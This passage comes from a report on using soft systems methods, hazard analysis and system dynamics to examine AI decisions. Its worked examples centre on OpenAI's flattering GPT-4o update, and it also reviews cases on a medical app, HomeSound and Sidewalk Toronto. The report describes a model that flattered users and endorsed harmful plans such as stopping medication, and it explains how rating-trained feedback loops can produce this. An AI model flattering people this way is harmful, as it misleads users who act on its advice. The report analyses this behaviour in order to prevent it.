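4. Work out how those circumstances could arise, for example through missing feedback or a mistaken belief about the model.

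A loss is a violation of anything a stakeholder values, so losses can include harm to privacy or creativity as well as injury. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about many harms AI can cause. Rismani and colleagues write that listing losses requires stakeholders to agree on which harms to prioritise. They recommend published lists of harms and participatory research as starting points. In their three cases, the lead author did the analysis after gathering information from developers and other experts.

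Soft systems methodology (SSM) and critical systems heuristics (CSH) could supply this first step. Investigators would use SSM's root definitions to identify what each party is trying to protect, and CSH's twelve questions to look for people whose losses nobody had listed. The analysis can start once the parties reach an accommodation on which losses to include, even if they rank those losses differently.

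The list of losses affects everything the engineers find afterwards. Suppose that in the GPT-4o inquiry the safety team lists harm to a person who follows flattering advice, and users attached to the model list the sudden end of an established use. The engineers then examine one control action, withdrawing a version of the model.

| Circumstances in which the action is unsafe | Loss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a version that people need for work its replacement cannot do | End of an established use |
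| OpenAI keeps a version that it knows endorses harmful plans | Harm from flattery |
| OpenAI withdraws a version before its users have tried the replacement | End of an established use |
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering version days after staff notice the problem | Harm from flattery |

If the list had included only harm from flattery, the engineers would have found no danger in withdrawing a version too early. With both losses listed, they need to withdraw a bad version quickly and also give users time, and these requirements can conflict. OpenAI could ease the conflict by reversing new updates immediately but giving long notice before it retires an established model, since few people have built anything around an update released last week. The conflict remains if an established model turns out to be dangerous.

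In the fourth step, the engineers would ask how OpenAI could come to keep a flattering version, and each answer would suggest a specific repair. One answer is that the release trial measured the same approval that the training rewarded. Another is missing feedback, if nobody asks users weeks later what happened after they took the model's advice.

Rismani and colleagues analyse more than the model, and one of their cases shows why. Researchers in the Netherlands are designing a system to warn doctors of a dangerous infection in premature babies. The model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstood an alarm and ordered the wrong medical test. If the hospital required doctors to follow the alarms, the model would in effect be directing the doctors, so the control diagram would have to change.

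PHASE has limits that matter for this combination. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. Trust between users and OpenAI, for example, would be hard to draw as an arrow on a control diagram. The analysts' values also affect the result, so the guideline recommends that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare findings. The evidence for PHASE so far comes from three cases and a pilot with graduate students.

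### Modelling feedback in the social setting

A control diagram shows that feedback exists, but not how its effects build up over months. System dynamics is a method for modelling that build-up. It represents quantities that rise and fall over time, and the feedback loops and delays that connect them.

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) proposed community-based system dynamics in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* as a way for developers to take account of the society in which a model will operate. They argue that everyone involved with a product has a causal theory, a belief about what causes the problem it is meant to solve. Each theory is incomplete, partly because people reason badly about feedback loops and delays, yet developers base important decisions on their own. With this method, the people affected help to build the system dynamics model, so that everyone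 can see and question the different theories.

An invented example shows what one might learn from such a model about training on user ratings. At first, 100 people regularly rate a chatbot's answers; 50 prefer agreeable answers and 50 prefer candid ones. The company trains each update on the ratings. As agreeable answers become more common, people who prefer candour lose interest and stop rating. Let *a* be the share of raters who prefer agreeable answers, and suppose that after each update a fraction 0.2 × *a* of the remaining raters who prefer candour stop.

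| | Raters who prefer candour | Raters who prefer agreement | Share preferring agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After 5 updates | 28 | 50 | 64% |
| After 10 updates | 13 | 50 | 79% |

Nobody has changed their mind, but the ratings suggest that users increasingly want agreement. Each update drives away more of the people whose ratings would have corrected it. The company could break the loop by asking a random sample of all users for ratings, including users who have stopped volunteering them.

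A user attached to the chatbot might propose a different loop, in which OpenAI makes the chatbot colder, people who valued its warmth leave, and the remaining ratings make coldness look popular. The two theories differ on who stops rating, so the company can check its records to see which is closer to the truth. The 0.2 in the example is made up, and a real team would have to estimate it. Even with an accurate model of the loop, the company would still have to decide how agreeable its chatbot should be.

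### Choosing the mix

A team that used all of these methods could run out of time before changing anything. Critical systems thinkers have developed two main ways to choose among them.

The first began with a grid that Jackson and Keys published in 1984. As Brocklesby explains, one side of the grid separates simple systems, whose parts interact predictably, from complex ones. The other side classifies relations among the people involved as unitary if they agree on the problem, pluralist if their views diverge, and coercive if the powerful can protect their own interests at others' expense. Systems engineering suits simple, unitary situations, SSM suits complex, pluralist ones, and CSH suits coercive ones.

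Flood and Jackson turned the grid into a procedure, Total Systems Intervention, in 1991. A team first looks at the organisation through several metaphors, including a machine, a brain, a culture, a coalition and a prison. It then chooses a dominant method for the main problem, with others in support. Jackson's current version, Critical Systems Practice, has four stages: Explore the situation, Produce a strategy, Intervene flexibly and Check on progress (Jackson, 2024, *Critical Systems Practice*). Five systemic perspectives now guide the exploration, and *Critical Systems Practice 1* describes that number as sufficient. Jackson also made evaluation mandatory, according to *Critical Systems Intervention* (Ogland and Evans, 2025).

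In the GPT-4o inquiry, a team that viewed the situation as a machine would notice the reward weights. Viewing it as a culture would draw attention to how little the testers' impressions counted, and viewing it as a prison would draw attention to users who could not take the model elsewhere. The team might make SSM its dominant method and use hazard analysis in support. If it later found that one executive was vetoing every proposal, it could switch to boundary questions.

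Ulrich objected to where Flood and Jackson placed his method. He thought people need to examine boundaries in any situation that might contain hidden complexity or disputed aims, because they cannot tell in advance whether it does. The GPT-4o case supports him. In April 2025, almost everyone agreed that the flattery was a fault, so a team using the grid could reasonably have called the situation unitary. The disagreement about what users valued became obvious only in August.

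Midgley, in *The Systemic Intervention Approach*, accepts Ulrich's point but adds that people cannot decide what to do by examining boundaries alone. In his alternative, systemic intervention, a team first asks who and what the work should include, then chooses methods that suit the purposes that emerge. The results may lead the team to redraw the boundaries and change the methods.

One of Midgley's cases began as a project to reduce waste at a food company in the Niger Delta. A standard project would have mapped the production process and looked for inefficiencies. Midgley and his colleagues also spoke to leaders of the surrounding community, who said the company was dumping animal waste, including carcasses, near people's homes. The managers had not mentioned this, although they knew about it and the environmental health inspectorate could fine them for it. The company and the community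 then looked for solutions in workshops that combined systems methods with industrial waste reduction. The company decided to turn the waste into biogas for a generator, which would also protect it from power cuts that sometimes killed whole batches of chicks.

The case shows how a wider boundary can change the problem that engineers work on. However, someone might have raised the dumping anyway, since residents had already complained to the inspectorate. The company also had too little waste to run the generator, so it had to double its chicken production, a drawback that a different critic might have questioned.

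Midgley distinguishes two ways of combining methods. One is to use them in sequence, so that each prepares for the next. In work on organised crime, agencies first mapped their different views of the problem and then designed an organisation for working together. The other is to merge them. Midgley and his colleagues combined the CSH questions with Ackoff's interactive planning, in which people design their ideal service. This let young people living on the streets and the professionals who worked with them each design new services.

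An AI team that already knows who is affected may find Jackson's stages easier to manage. A team that doesn't is safer with Midgley's approach, because it is less likely to choose a method for the wrong problem. Both require considerable judgement and a wide knowledge of methods, which few people have. Brocklesby cites a survey of 163 interventions by 64 practitioners, who often combined mathematical methods with one another but rarely with soft ones. Kotiadis and Mingers (2014) suggest in *Combining problem structuring methods with simulation* that personality and the difficulty of switching between ways of thinking partly explain this. A developer may do better to pair a facilitator with a safety engineer than to look for one person who can do both jobs.

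### The objection that the methods contradict each other

A safety engineer's control diagram is meant to describe a real system, but an SSM model is not. The two belong to different paradigms, which are sets of assumptions about what exists, what counts as knowledge, what is valuable and how to work properly. If two methods rest on incompatible assumptions, it is hard to see what a conclusion drawn from both would mean.

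Tsoukas objected in 1993 that Total Systems Intervention can be used to combine methods only if those methods are neutral techniques. If each method instead shapes what its users take reality to be, the methods have very little in common. Tsoukas also found a contradiction in Flood and Jackson's work. They held that systems exist in people's minds, yet criticised other methods for failing in "coercive contexts", which implies that coercion exists whatever an analyst thinks.

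Flood and Jackson had defended their position with Habermas's idea that all human beings have three basic interests: a technical interest in predicting and controlling their surroundings, a practical interest in understanding one another, and an interest in emancipation. They argued that hard, soft and critical methods each serve one of these interests, so people need all three. Tsoukas replied that this conflicts with Jackson's earlier criticisms. If hard and soft methods misdescribe social life, as Jackson had argued, they are wrong everywhere, not just unsuited to some tasks.

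Midgley argues instead that every claim to knowledge depends on a judgement about what to include, whether the claim is about the world or about the people trying to understand it. No theory covers everything, so someone can use different theories for different purposes without treating any of them as complete. This makes it reasonable to use both kinds of method, but is less help when they give conflicting answers to the same question. Bowers, in *Developments in Critical Systems Theory*, calls the problem of incompatible paradigms "still unresolved".

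A team can work without resolving this objection, but it points to a mistake that is easy to make when passing results from one method to another. In the GPT-4o inquiry, the attached users' activity model proposes trying out a replacement with the people who will use it. An engineer who copied that proposal into a control diagram would credit OpenAI with a safeguard it may not have. A facilitator could make the opposite mistake and treat a measured rate of harmful answers as one more point of view.

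The remedy is to label everything passed between the methods as an agreed aim, a proposed activity or a tested fact. This would prevent the error most likely to hurt someone, though it would not answer Tsoukas's philosophical objection.

### Scoring three responses to the GPT-4o update

A group with a short list of options may want to compare them numerically. In *A multi-methodological combination of the Strategic Choice Approach*, Lami and Todella combined strategic choice with the Analytic Network Process, a technique for weighing criteria that may influence one another. They tested the combination on plans for a former hospital in Italy. The example below uses a simpler method with invented scores and weights.

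Suppose OpenAI has restored the earlier GPT-4o and is considering three ways to prevent a repeat. It could retrain the model with less weight on user ratings. It could add a release gate, which would require every update to pass a test for flattery and let expert testers stop a launch. Or it could give users notice of changes and a choice of versions. The group scores each option from 0 to 10 on three criteria, where higher is better.

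| | Less flattery | Speed | Keeping what users value | Total with safety team's weights | Total with attached users' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Release gate | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Notice and choice | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The safety team weights the three criteria 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its total for retraining is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8. The attached users weight the criteria 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each group ranks the other's first choice last, and both rank the release gate second.

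To combine the totals, let *s* be the share of influence that the safety team has, with the attached users having the rest. The combined totals are then:

- Retrain: 3.8 + 3.0*s*
- Release gate: 5.6 + 0.5*s*
- Notice and choice: 7.0 − 3.5*s*

The gate scores highest when *s*, the safety team's share of the weighting, is between 0.35 and 0.72. Notice and choice leads below that range, and retraining leads above it. If the two groups have equal influence, the totals are 5.85 for the gate, 5.3 for retraining and 5.25 for notice and choice. The groups can support the gate without agreeing on exactly how much influence each should have.

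The result depends more on some scores than on others. If further tests raised retraining's score for less flattery from 8 to 9, the gate would still lead at equal influence, by 5.85 to 5.75. But if the gate scored 4 instead of 5 for keeping what users value, it would lead only when *s* was between 0.44 and 0.60. If it scored 3, it would never lead. The group should therefore find out whether the gate would protect what users value before it measures flattery more precisely.

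### What the total leaves out

Some of the people affected belong to neither group, such as someone who stopped taking medication because ChatGPT approved of the idea, or that person's family. Giving these people a third set of weights would not be enough, because all three options are about future updates. If the group added a criterion for helping people the April update had already harmed, every option would score close to zero. The ranking would barely change, but the group would see from the low scores that an option was missing. OpenAI could, for example, warn everyone who used the faulty version that its advice might have been unsafe.

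A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. With the attached users' weights, notice and choice wins easily even though it scores only 2 for less flattery. If a score below 4 means that the model still sometimes encourages people to stop necessary treatment, no amount of warmth should make up for it.

The group can deal with this by setting minimum scores before adding up the scores. A minimum of 4 for less flattery would rule out notice and choice on its own. The attached users might ask for a minimum of 3 for keeping what they value, which would rule out retraining. The gate would then be the only option left, whatever the weights. A party could misuse a minimum to rule out an option it dislikes, so the group should agree on the minimums, with reasons, before anyone sees the scores.

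The table also presents the options as alternatives, although OpenAI could combine them. A release gate with eight weeks' notice before retirements might suit both groups better than the gate alone. The group would have to score that package as a new option rather than add the existing scores, because the two measures might interfere with each other. For instance, longer notice might delay a launch that had already passed the gate.

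### How formal preference aggregation differs

Researchers in social choice theory study rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose using such rules throughout an AI system's development, from collecting and labelling data to choosing the training objective. Their first decision point is whether to build the system at all, a choice that Amsterdam never offered its Participation Council. They evaluate rules by axioms, precisely stated properties that a fair rule should have. One familiar axiom is that the result must not depend on which voter cast which ballot.

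In the scoring example, the winner depends on the rule. Suppose the safety team's ranking has 60% of the votes and the attached users' ranking has 40%. Retraining wins a majority vote because 60% put it first. It also wins a Borda count, in which each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Retraining averages 1.2 points per voter, the gate 1.0, and notice and choice 0.8. But in the weighted sum with the same shares, the gate beats retraining by 5.9 to 5.6.

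The results differ because the voting rules use only the order of the options, while the weighted sum also uses how far apart they are. Moving from retraining to the gate lowers the safety team's score slightly (6.8 to 6.1) but raises the attached users' score a lot (3.8 to 5.6). This favors the gate only if a point means the same to both groups, and a group could gain an advantage by exaggerating its scores. Rankings avoid this particular problem, but they don't show who would be hurt most.

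Any of these rules needs a list of options and some preferences as inputs. Much of the work in SSM and CSH comes earlier, when people argue over what the options are and whose preferences count, and sometimes change their minds. Bachmann and colleagues describe their framework as a complement to participatory work, and say that people without technical expertise will typically need deliberation to form preferences. They also want a democratic process, such as a council with expert advisers, to decide the relative weight of different groups. In the GPT-4o example, such a council would choose *s*.

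Formal voting rules are easier to check than a workshop because anyone with the ballots can repeat the calculation, whereas a facilitator can steer a discussion without anyone noticing. It makes sense to use soft methods first to find the options and the limits, then a published voting rule if many people have to choose among the options that remain.

### Recording what to do now and later

A strategic choice workshop normally ends with a progress package, a grid in which the group separates what it will do now from what it will leave until later. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Choice Approach* uses another name, "commitment package", and stresses that the group should set a date for each decision it leaves open. A package for the GPT-4o example might look like this:

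| | Decisions | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Adopt the release gate, and warn people who used the faulty version | Ask users to try the next update on their own work, to see whether the gate protects what they value |
| Later | Set a notice period before the next model retirement | If flattery returns despite the gate, restore the previous version and reconsider retraining |

The group can act on the gate while leaving other decisions open. Hobbs reports that a planner in an early trial of the approach in Teesside, in north-east England, valued this flexibility because the future was uncertain. But the stronger party can easily avoid a decision by postponing it. The attached users should ask for a date and a named person to be recorded beside the notice period, since they may have accepted the gate only because they expected the notice too.

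## What happened when the methods were applied to AI and data systems

The GPT-4o inquiry is imaginary, but researchers have applied soft systems methodology (SSM) and critical systems heuristics (CSH) to a medical app, a sound-monitoring system for elderly people and a plan for a "smart" district of Toronto. In the first two cases, the methods changed what participants thought the system was for. None of the three cases shows whether the methods led to a better system.

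### A medical app that did not exist

During the covid-19 pandemic, developers quickly built apps that let doctors monitor patients at home. Goirand, Austin and Clay-Williams (2023), in *Mapping the flow of knowledge as guidance for ethics implementation*, explored how patients, doctors and developers could discuss the ethics of such an app together. They invented an app that combined functions of real ones. A patient would record vital signs and answer survey questions. A machine learning system would use the data to advise the patient's general practitioner and help health agencies track clusters of infection.

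The researchers recruited 25 people through their own social and professional networks. Some were patients or carers, some worked in general practice, and some developed or sold technology. After watching a seven-minute video about the app, they met online in three groups for 90 minutes each. The first group received a simple diagram with the app in the middle, linked to the GP and the patient. Its members added the information each party would pass to the others, then discussed questions based on CSH, such as who should benefit and who should be able to opt out. Each later group continued from the previous group's diagram. Goirand then interviewed 23 of the participants individually.

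The first group, which had more GPs than technical people, wanted the patient at the centre of the diagram. In the second group, where technical people outnumbered GPs, the data became the centre. People putting what they know best in the middle may not fully explain this difference, because a patient representative drew the data-centred version. The second group also started from the first group's revised diagram, so the order of the meetings may have mattered. A data scientist in the third group later said that the AI had no single place in the diagram because it was spread among all the parties.

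Participants also added parties that the researchers had left out, including the media, hospitals, the medical regulator and the organisations that hold health records. They asked what would happen to people who could not or would not use the app, and whether refusing might affect their ability to work. The original purpose was to help GPs make better-informed decisions and avoid infection. Participants added the aims of helping patients manage their illness and increasing the developer's revenue.

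Twenty of the 21 people who answered the exit polls felt that the others had heard them. Only six felt that they had made a difference, while seven were neutral and seven fell between those two positions. Recorded speaking times were also uneven.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Median speaking time (min:sec) | 5:58 | 5:32 | 3:46 |
| Longest speaking time (min:sec) | 14:51 | 11:06 | 16:56 |
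| Longest speaker's share of the total | 28% | 22% | 33% |

In every group, a technical expert spoke the longest. One participant from general practice, who spoke for less than two and a half minutes, said the discussion had become specialised so quickly that she wondered whether she was the right person to take part. But the person who spoke least across all the groups, for 1 minute 36 seconds, rated his own knowledge of AI at six out of seven. He found the others hard to follow and would have preferred people with similar backgrounds.

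Speaking time is also an imperfect measure of influence. The data scientist who talked for nearly 17 minutes spent some of that time explaining his work, which he compared to a food processor whose output depends on the vegetables that go in. A GP in the group said she had learned from him. A facilitator could keep this benefit by hearing from patients and clinicians first, and asking the experts to explain when someone has a question.

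Because the app was fictitious, nobody had to give up money or delay a launch to accommodate anyone else. The groups included no investors or finance managers, and all but two participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Goirand ran every session and coded all the data herself, although she kept a journal to make her influence visible. No comparison group discussed the app without SSM or CSH, so an ordinary well-run discussion might have produced a similar list of concerns.

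The study also used only part of SSM. Its diagram showed information passing between existing parties rather than the activities needed to achieve a purpose, so the study would not count as SSM under the stricter definition that Checkland endorsed. It is better evidence about discussions guided by a diagram and boundary questions than about SSM.

### Six maps of HomeSound

The developers of HomeSound, a project in Spain, wanted to put networks of microphones in the homes of frail elderly people, with software to detect unusual sounds. These sounds might indicate an accident, or a change of routine that could be an early sign of dementia. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* (Duboc, McCord and colleagues, 2019) describes using CSH while the project team was still working out what the system should do.

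A requirements engineer, whose job is to establish what software must do, worked through CSH's twelve questions with two researchers who knew the method. They called each set of answers an ideal map and criticised each map before making the next.

| Map | New source | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer's memory of conversations with developers, charities, families and carers | The purpose was greater independence; measures included years living alone at home |
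| 2 | Notes from earlier meetings and interviews | Families' peace of mind joined the purpose; society and the healthcare system became secondary beneficiaries |
| 3 | A social worker and a psychologist | The system would provide security, not independence; new measures included social support and carers' anxiety |
| 4 | A philosopher who studies the effects of technology on ethics and privacy | Autonomy became a primary aim, with a clearer definition of self-determination |
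| 5 | An IT security specialist | The map listed the risks of microphones in the home and added repeated security audits |
| 6 | A standard template for software requirements | The team classed some of the wider social aims as unrealistic |

The change from independence to security came from the social worker and the psychologist, who pointed out that the system couldn't meet an elderly person's physical and emotional needs. For example, a microphone can help summon someone after a fall, but it can't cook a meal or keep anyone company.

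The first map's measures could therefore have counted a bad result as a success. Suppose a lonely woman wants to move to a care home, but her family feels reassured by the microphones and persuades her to stay for two more years. Her "years living alone at home" would increase. The first map also treated a fall in distressed calls to carers as a sign that the system was working. In the third map, this was a false guarantor. Someone whose calls fall from ten a month to two may be happier, or may have stopped expecting an answer.

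The interview with the philosopher revealed a conflict between safety and self-determination. Elderly people should have the right to decide when to get help, but a system that alerts their families automatically could take that decision away from them. Someone might fall, get up unhurt and prefer not to tell their daughter. According to Duboc and colleagues, the developers had not questioned these ideas before the exercise.

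The security specialist went further and doubted whether listening to people's homes was the best solution. The team then realised that discussing how to reduce the risks could distract them from asking whether the project was morally justified. The maps record this doubt but give no one the authority to act on it, and the team went on to write the requirements.

Elderly people's views were missing from all six maps. When Duboc and colleagues wrote in 2019, they were still working to include those views and had not yet produced a new map. Professionals and families had therefore defined self-determination for the people who were supposed to have it. They may have done this well, and some elderly people may be unable to describe a problem, which was one reason for building the system. But CSH holds that people affected by a plan should have a chance to challenge it, and the elderly people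 whose lives the microphones would affect had not yet had that chance.

The best argument for CSH is that its questions led the team to some of the four specialists it interviewed. The team went to the social worker and the psychologist because of doubts about the measures of success, and a review of the fourth map showed that the team had neglected security. However, an engineer who happened to interview the same specialists could have learned the same things without CSH. The documented results are changes to aims, measures and requirements. They don't include a finished device or evidence of how elderly people fared with one.

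### Sidewalk Toronto, judged from outside

*Sidewalk and Toronto* (McCord and Becker, 2019) also applies CSH, this time to the plan for Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. McCord and Becker both worked on the HomeSound study but had no role in the Quayside project. Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, had chosen Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as its partner. Sidewalk Labs expected Quayside to become the "most measurable community in the world", where sensors and software would help manage things like energy and transport.

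McCord and Becker used official documents, press articles and reports on public consultation, and attended several planning sessions. They set out the official answers to the twelve questions, then compared those answers with existing criticisms from housing groups, privacy experts and others.

Housing shows how a measure of improvement can change who benefits. The planners promised that 40% of homes would be affordable, but they used the city's definition, which only required a price below the market rate. For example, a flat with a market rent of $2,500 a month would count as affordable at $2,000, but a household earning $5,000 a month would spend 40% of its income on it. Housing advocates generally set the limit at 30%. The planners also reserved half of the affordable homes for middle-income households, so only 20% of the homes were for people on low incomes.

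The second example concerned the data collected by the sensors. After criticism, the planners proposed an independent trust to govern it. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser because the plan did not require companies to anonymise data at the point of collection. McCord and Becker thought that this argument about privacy left out ownership. Even perfect anonymisation would not change who made the rules, and Sidewalk Labs could still control the systems that collected and stored the data, which would give the company an advantage over local firms.

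The planners had consulted the public through meetings that drew hundreds of people, a panel of residents that wrote reports, and a summer camp for children. But Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs had already set the plan's overall purpose, and participants mostly commented on parts of the plan. McCord and Becker concluded that the process represented the public without including it.

The critique has a similar weakness, as its authors partly acknowledge. They wrote it from their own standpoint and would have liked help from a wider range of people. The objections they relied on most were already public. CSH helped them connect the arguments about housing, privacy and ownership, but there is little sign that it uncovered any new concerns.

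Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said economic uncertainty early in the pandemic had made the project too difficult to finance without giving up core parts of the plan. Years of public opposition may have made the company less willing to continue, but there is no evidence that the CSH critique affected its decision. The cancellation doesn't show that the critique was correct either, since a fairer plan could have run into the same financial trouble.

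### Using AI to build the models

More recent work uses AI to carry out parts of the methods. In March 2025, a systems researcher asked Grok 3, xAI's chatbot, for SSM root definitions that reflected different parties' views of the war between Russia and Ukraine. The chatbot produced several, with their CATWOE elements, and the researcher refined one into an activity model over multiple rounds. The researcher concluded that people no longer need to know how to build such models, only how to use them in an inquiry.

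The exercise shows that a chatbot can produce models in the right form. But one researcher did it with the chatbot, and the parties to the war took no part. Using a chatbot also saves less time than it seems to, because building the models is the quickest part of an inquiry. A user who has never learned to build these models may also miss a basic error, such as confusing a resource with the thing that the transformation changes.

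Some experimental evidence suggests that skill still matters. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) asked 280 designers to find new ways of looking at a problem. In one task, a growing office could no longer agree on where to have lunch together, and one highly rated answer turned the decision into a game. Some designers worked alone. Others had GPT-4o generate complete answers, talked with it freely, or used it in a nine-step process. Fifteen designers with a good understanding of reframing then rated the answers without knowing how the participants had produced them.

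Answers produced with and without the model did not differ significantly in novelty or usefulness. Among the people who used the model, those who understood reframing better produced more novel answers. The experiment took place in August 2024, and current models are much more capable, so the overall result may be out of date. The experiment also measured how good the answers seemed to other designers, not whether they reflected anyone's actual view of the lunch problem.

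AI may be more useful for preparation. In *Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform*, Yearworth (2025) proposes using machine learning to sort very large collections of documents, so that a group can start from a rough map of causes. *ECHO* (2025) includes a prompt for a chatbot to list both the people who shape a system and those it only affects. For a tool that screens job applicants, the list included applicants' families and labour unions. An investigator could easily have forgotten either group, and checking the suggestions takes almost no effort. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei et al. (2026) use a language model to draft a description of a planning problem from several perspectives, with people checking each step.

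*SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) presents a Google Research platform with a similar aim. The platform supports system dynamics, not SSM or CSH, and continues Martin's earlier work on building system dynamics models with the communities they describe. It stores published models of social problems. An AI assistant explains their diagrams in ordinary language and can turn a user's description of a problem into a new diagram. A tenants' association could in principle use it to examine a model of evictions without learning the notation.

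Sethi and colleagues did only "cursory tests" of the assistant and acknowledge that language models often make things up. One reversed arrow in a feedback diagram can turn good advice into bad, and someone who can't read the notation is unlikely to notice. Their paper describes the software but reports no trial in which a community used it to change an AI system.

### Translating a worldview into engineering notation

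Engineers can lose some of the meaning of an SSM inquiry's results when they turn them into a design. In *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2*, Harrison, Carlin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by giving each CATWOE element a fixed place in SysML v2, a language that engineers use to describe complex systems. For example, the transformation becomes a "use case", and environmental constraints become requirements. An engineer can then trace a design decision back to the person whose concern it addresses.

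Harrison and colleagues use the example of a company's procedure for giving new employees access to software. A manager asks the IT department for a licence, and IT assigns one if any are available. The notation handles the limit on licences well. If the company has 50 licences and IT has assigned them all, the model implies that the next request must fail. The worldview behind the procedure is the belief that new employees should get appropriate access and that the company should keep track of its licences. They store this belief as a text note attached to the model, but the software can't test whether it is reasonable or whether anyone disagrees with it.

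The example also has only one root definition, from a single interview with the manager. It names the manager as the only customer, although the new employee is the one who needs the software. A second definition from the employee's point of view might have been about being able to start work on the first day, and the difference between the two definitions could have started a discussion.

Harrison and colleagues say their approach addresses the risk of solving the wrong problem because the context "is no longer ambiguous". Precise notation does make an engineer less likely to misread the manager, but a precise record of one person's view can make it look as though everyone agrees with it. The method would be safer if each design kept at least two conflicting worldviews and noted how the parties dealt with the conflict. Harrison and colleagues leave tests with a wider range of stakeholders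 to future work.

### What is lost when a model supplies the worldviews

Several researchers have considered using language models to speak for people absent from a discussion. Fulay and Roy (*The Empty Chair*, 2025) tried this at a student assembly on reducing a university's carbon emissions. The 19 delegates were young, educated and already interested in sustainability. During a one-hour session, a tool transcribed their conversations and invented people whom their decisions might affect, such as the owner of a small local business. It gave each one a short biography, some objections and a question for a panel of experts.

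The delegates said the tool had started discussions about views they had overlooked, and some added questions about small businesses to the list for the panel. They were less impressed by the questions it wrote, which some found too general. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but Fulay and Roy do not attribute this change to the tool because the delegates had also spent the day in other discussions. One delegate feared the tool could stifle diverse voices by "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

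That delegate had a point. The characters often included university maintenance staff, who would have to carry out the assembly's proposals, but these simulated workers were useful here mainly as a reminder that real ones were missing. The organisers could have invited some, since they worked at the same university.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) cites studies in which they stereotyped the groups they were meant to represent and understated the differences within those groups. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), researchers who rehearsed their interviews with simulated participants wanted more varied answers.

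An invented example shows why this is a serious problem for SSM. Suppose 85% of a city's tenants want to stay in their homes for as long as possible, and 15% would leave if they got their deposits back quickly. A team that interviews ten tenants at random has about an 80% chance of meeting at least one who wants to leave. If a chatbot always gives the typical tenant's view, the team could ask it a hundred times and never hear the minority's view. That view might make an accommodation possible, since some landlords would happily return a deposit early.

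Real people can also correct the investigators, as they did with the rich pictures that Checkland's group drew. Harrison and colleagues warn of an "inference gap" when interviewers draw the picture themselves and misunderstand or invent part of the context. Using a language model to write all the worldviews widens this gap, because nobody in the conversation has lived through the situation. And if OpenAI used its own model to write the worldviews of people harmed by that model's answers, the evidence would come from the system under investigation.

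A more basic difficulty is that a simulated tenant does not have to live with any accommodation the parties reach. It cannot move out or complain to a regulator, so a company loses nothing by disappointing it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* warns that simulated participants can create an illusion of involvement while the real stakeholders remain silent.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) offers a reasonable reply to the complaint about accuracy, arguing that theory can settle only so much and that researchers should test simulations against real people. Simulations may well improve. One that predicted tenants' answers almost perfectly would be a good way to prepare for a meeting with them, but it would not give anyone the tenants' consent. *Justice After Identity* (2026), which considers simulated moral judgements, similarly concludes that affected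 people must be able to correct a model's account of them, challenge the weight it gives to different views, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice.

A team can still get much of the benefit by interviewing people first, so that a fluent draft doesn't influence what they say, and then asking a model which groups or objections are missing. The notes should label each worldview as coming from a person, a document or a model. A worldview from a model remains a guess until someone from the group it describes has corrected it.

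### No published use on a frontier model

No published study appears to have used SSM or CSH on the training or release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), though a developer may have done so privately. Researchers who work on soft methods have also been interested in how AI might affect the methods, which was the topic of EURO's *Impact of AI on Soft OR* (2025), a session at a European conference on operational research.

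OpenAI's surveys of public preferences and Anthropic's experiment with publicly written principles come closest in purpose. Both asked people what a model should do, but neither was an SSM or CSH inquiry. The work on the medical app and HomeSound was closer in method, but each system had one main purpose and a fairly short list of people to consult. People use a frontier model for tasks as different as homework and eviction letters, so even a long list of affected groups would be incomplete.

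These methods are also slow, which is another obstacle. The HomeSound team had time to stop after each map and look for another person to interview. An inquiry of this kind could not have kept up with the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. But it could have examined the release rules beforehand, when OpenAI was deciding which test results would block a launch.

Lack of access is only part of the explanation. An SSM inquiry into a release would need the cooperation of the developer's staff, which outsiders can't demand. But McCord and Becker needed no permission from Sidewalk Labs. Anyone could likewise apply the twelve questions to a public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec and invite affected people to correct the answers.

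A developer that wanted to try the methods properly could start with one decision it has not yet made, such as how much notice to give before retiring a model. It could keep every version of the answers with the reason for each change, as HomeSound did, and record who spoke, as the medical app study did. It would also have to record its final decision and later ask the people affected how it had turned out, which neither study did.

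## How strong the evidence is that the methods work

Saying that soft methods "work" can mean four things: that participants learn, that their diagnosis improves, that they choose a better intervention, or that outcomes improve for the people affected. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A team reviewing the landlord letters could understand the tenants perfectly and still choose a rule that landlords can easily evade. Researchers have studied the first claim far more than the last, and the studies that applied these methods to AI tested none of the four against an alternative.

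### Forty-nine studies in healthcare

Soft systems methodology (SSM) is best documented in healthcare. For *Change and improvement 50 years in the making* (2020), Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite searched six databases and found 49 empirical studies from 1986 to 2019. Of these, 43 were case studies and two were experiments.

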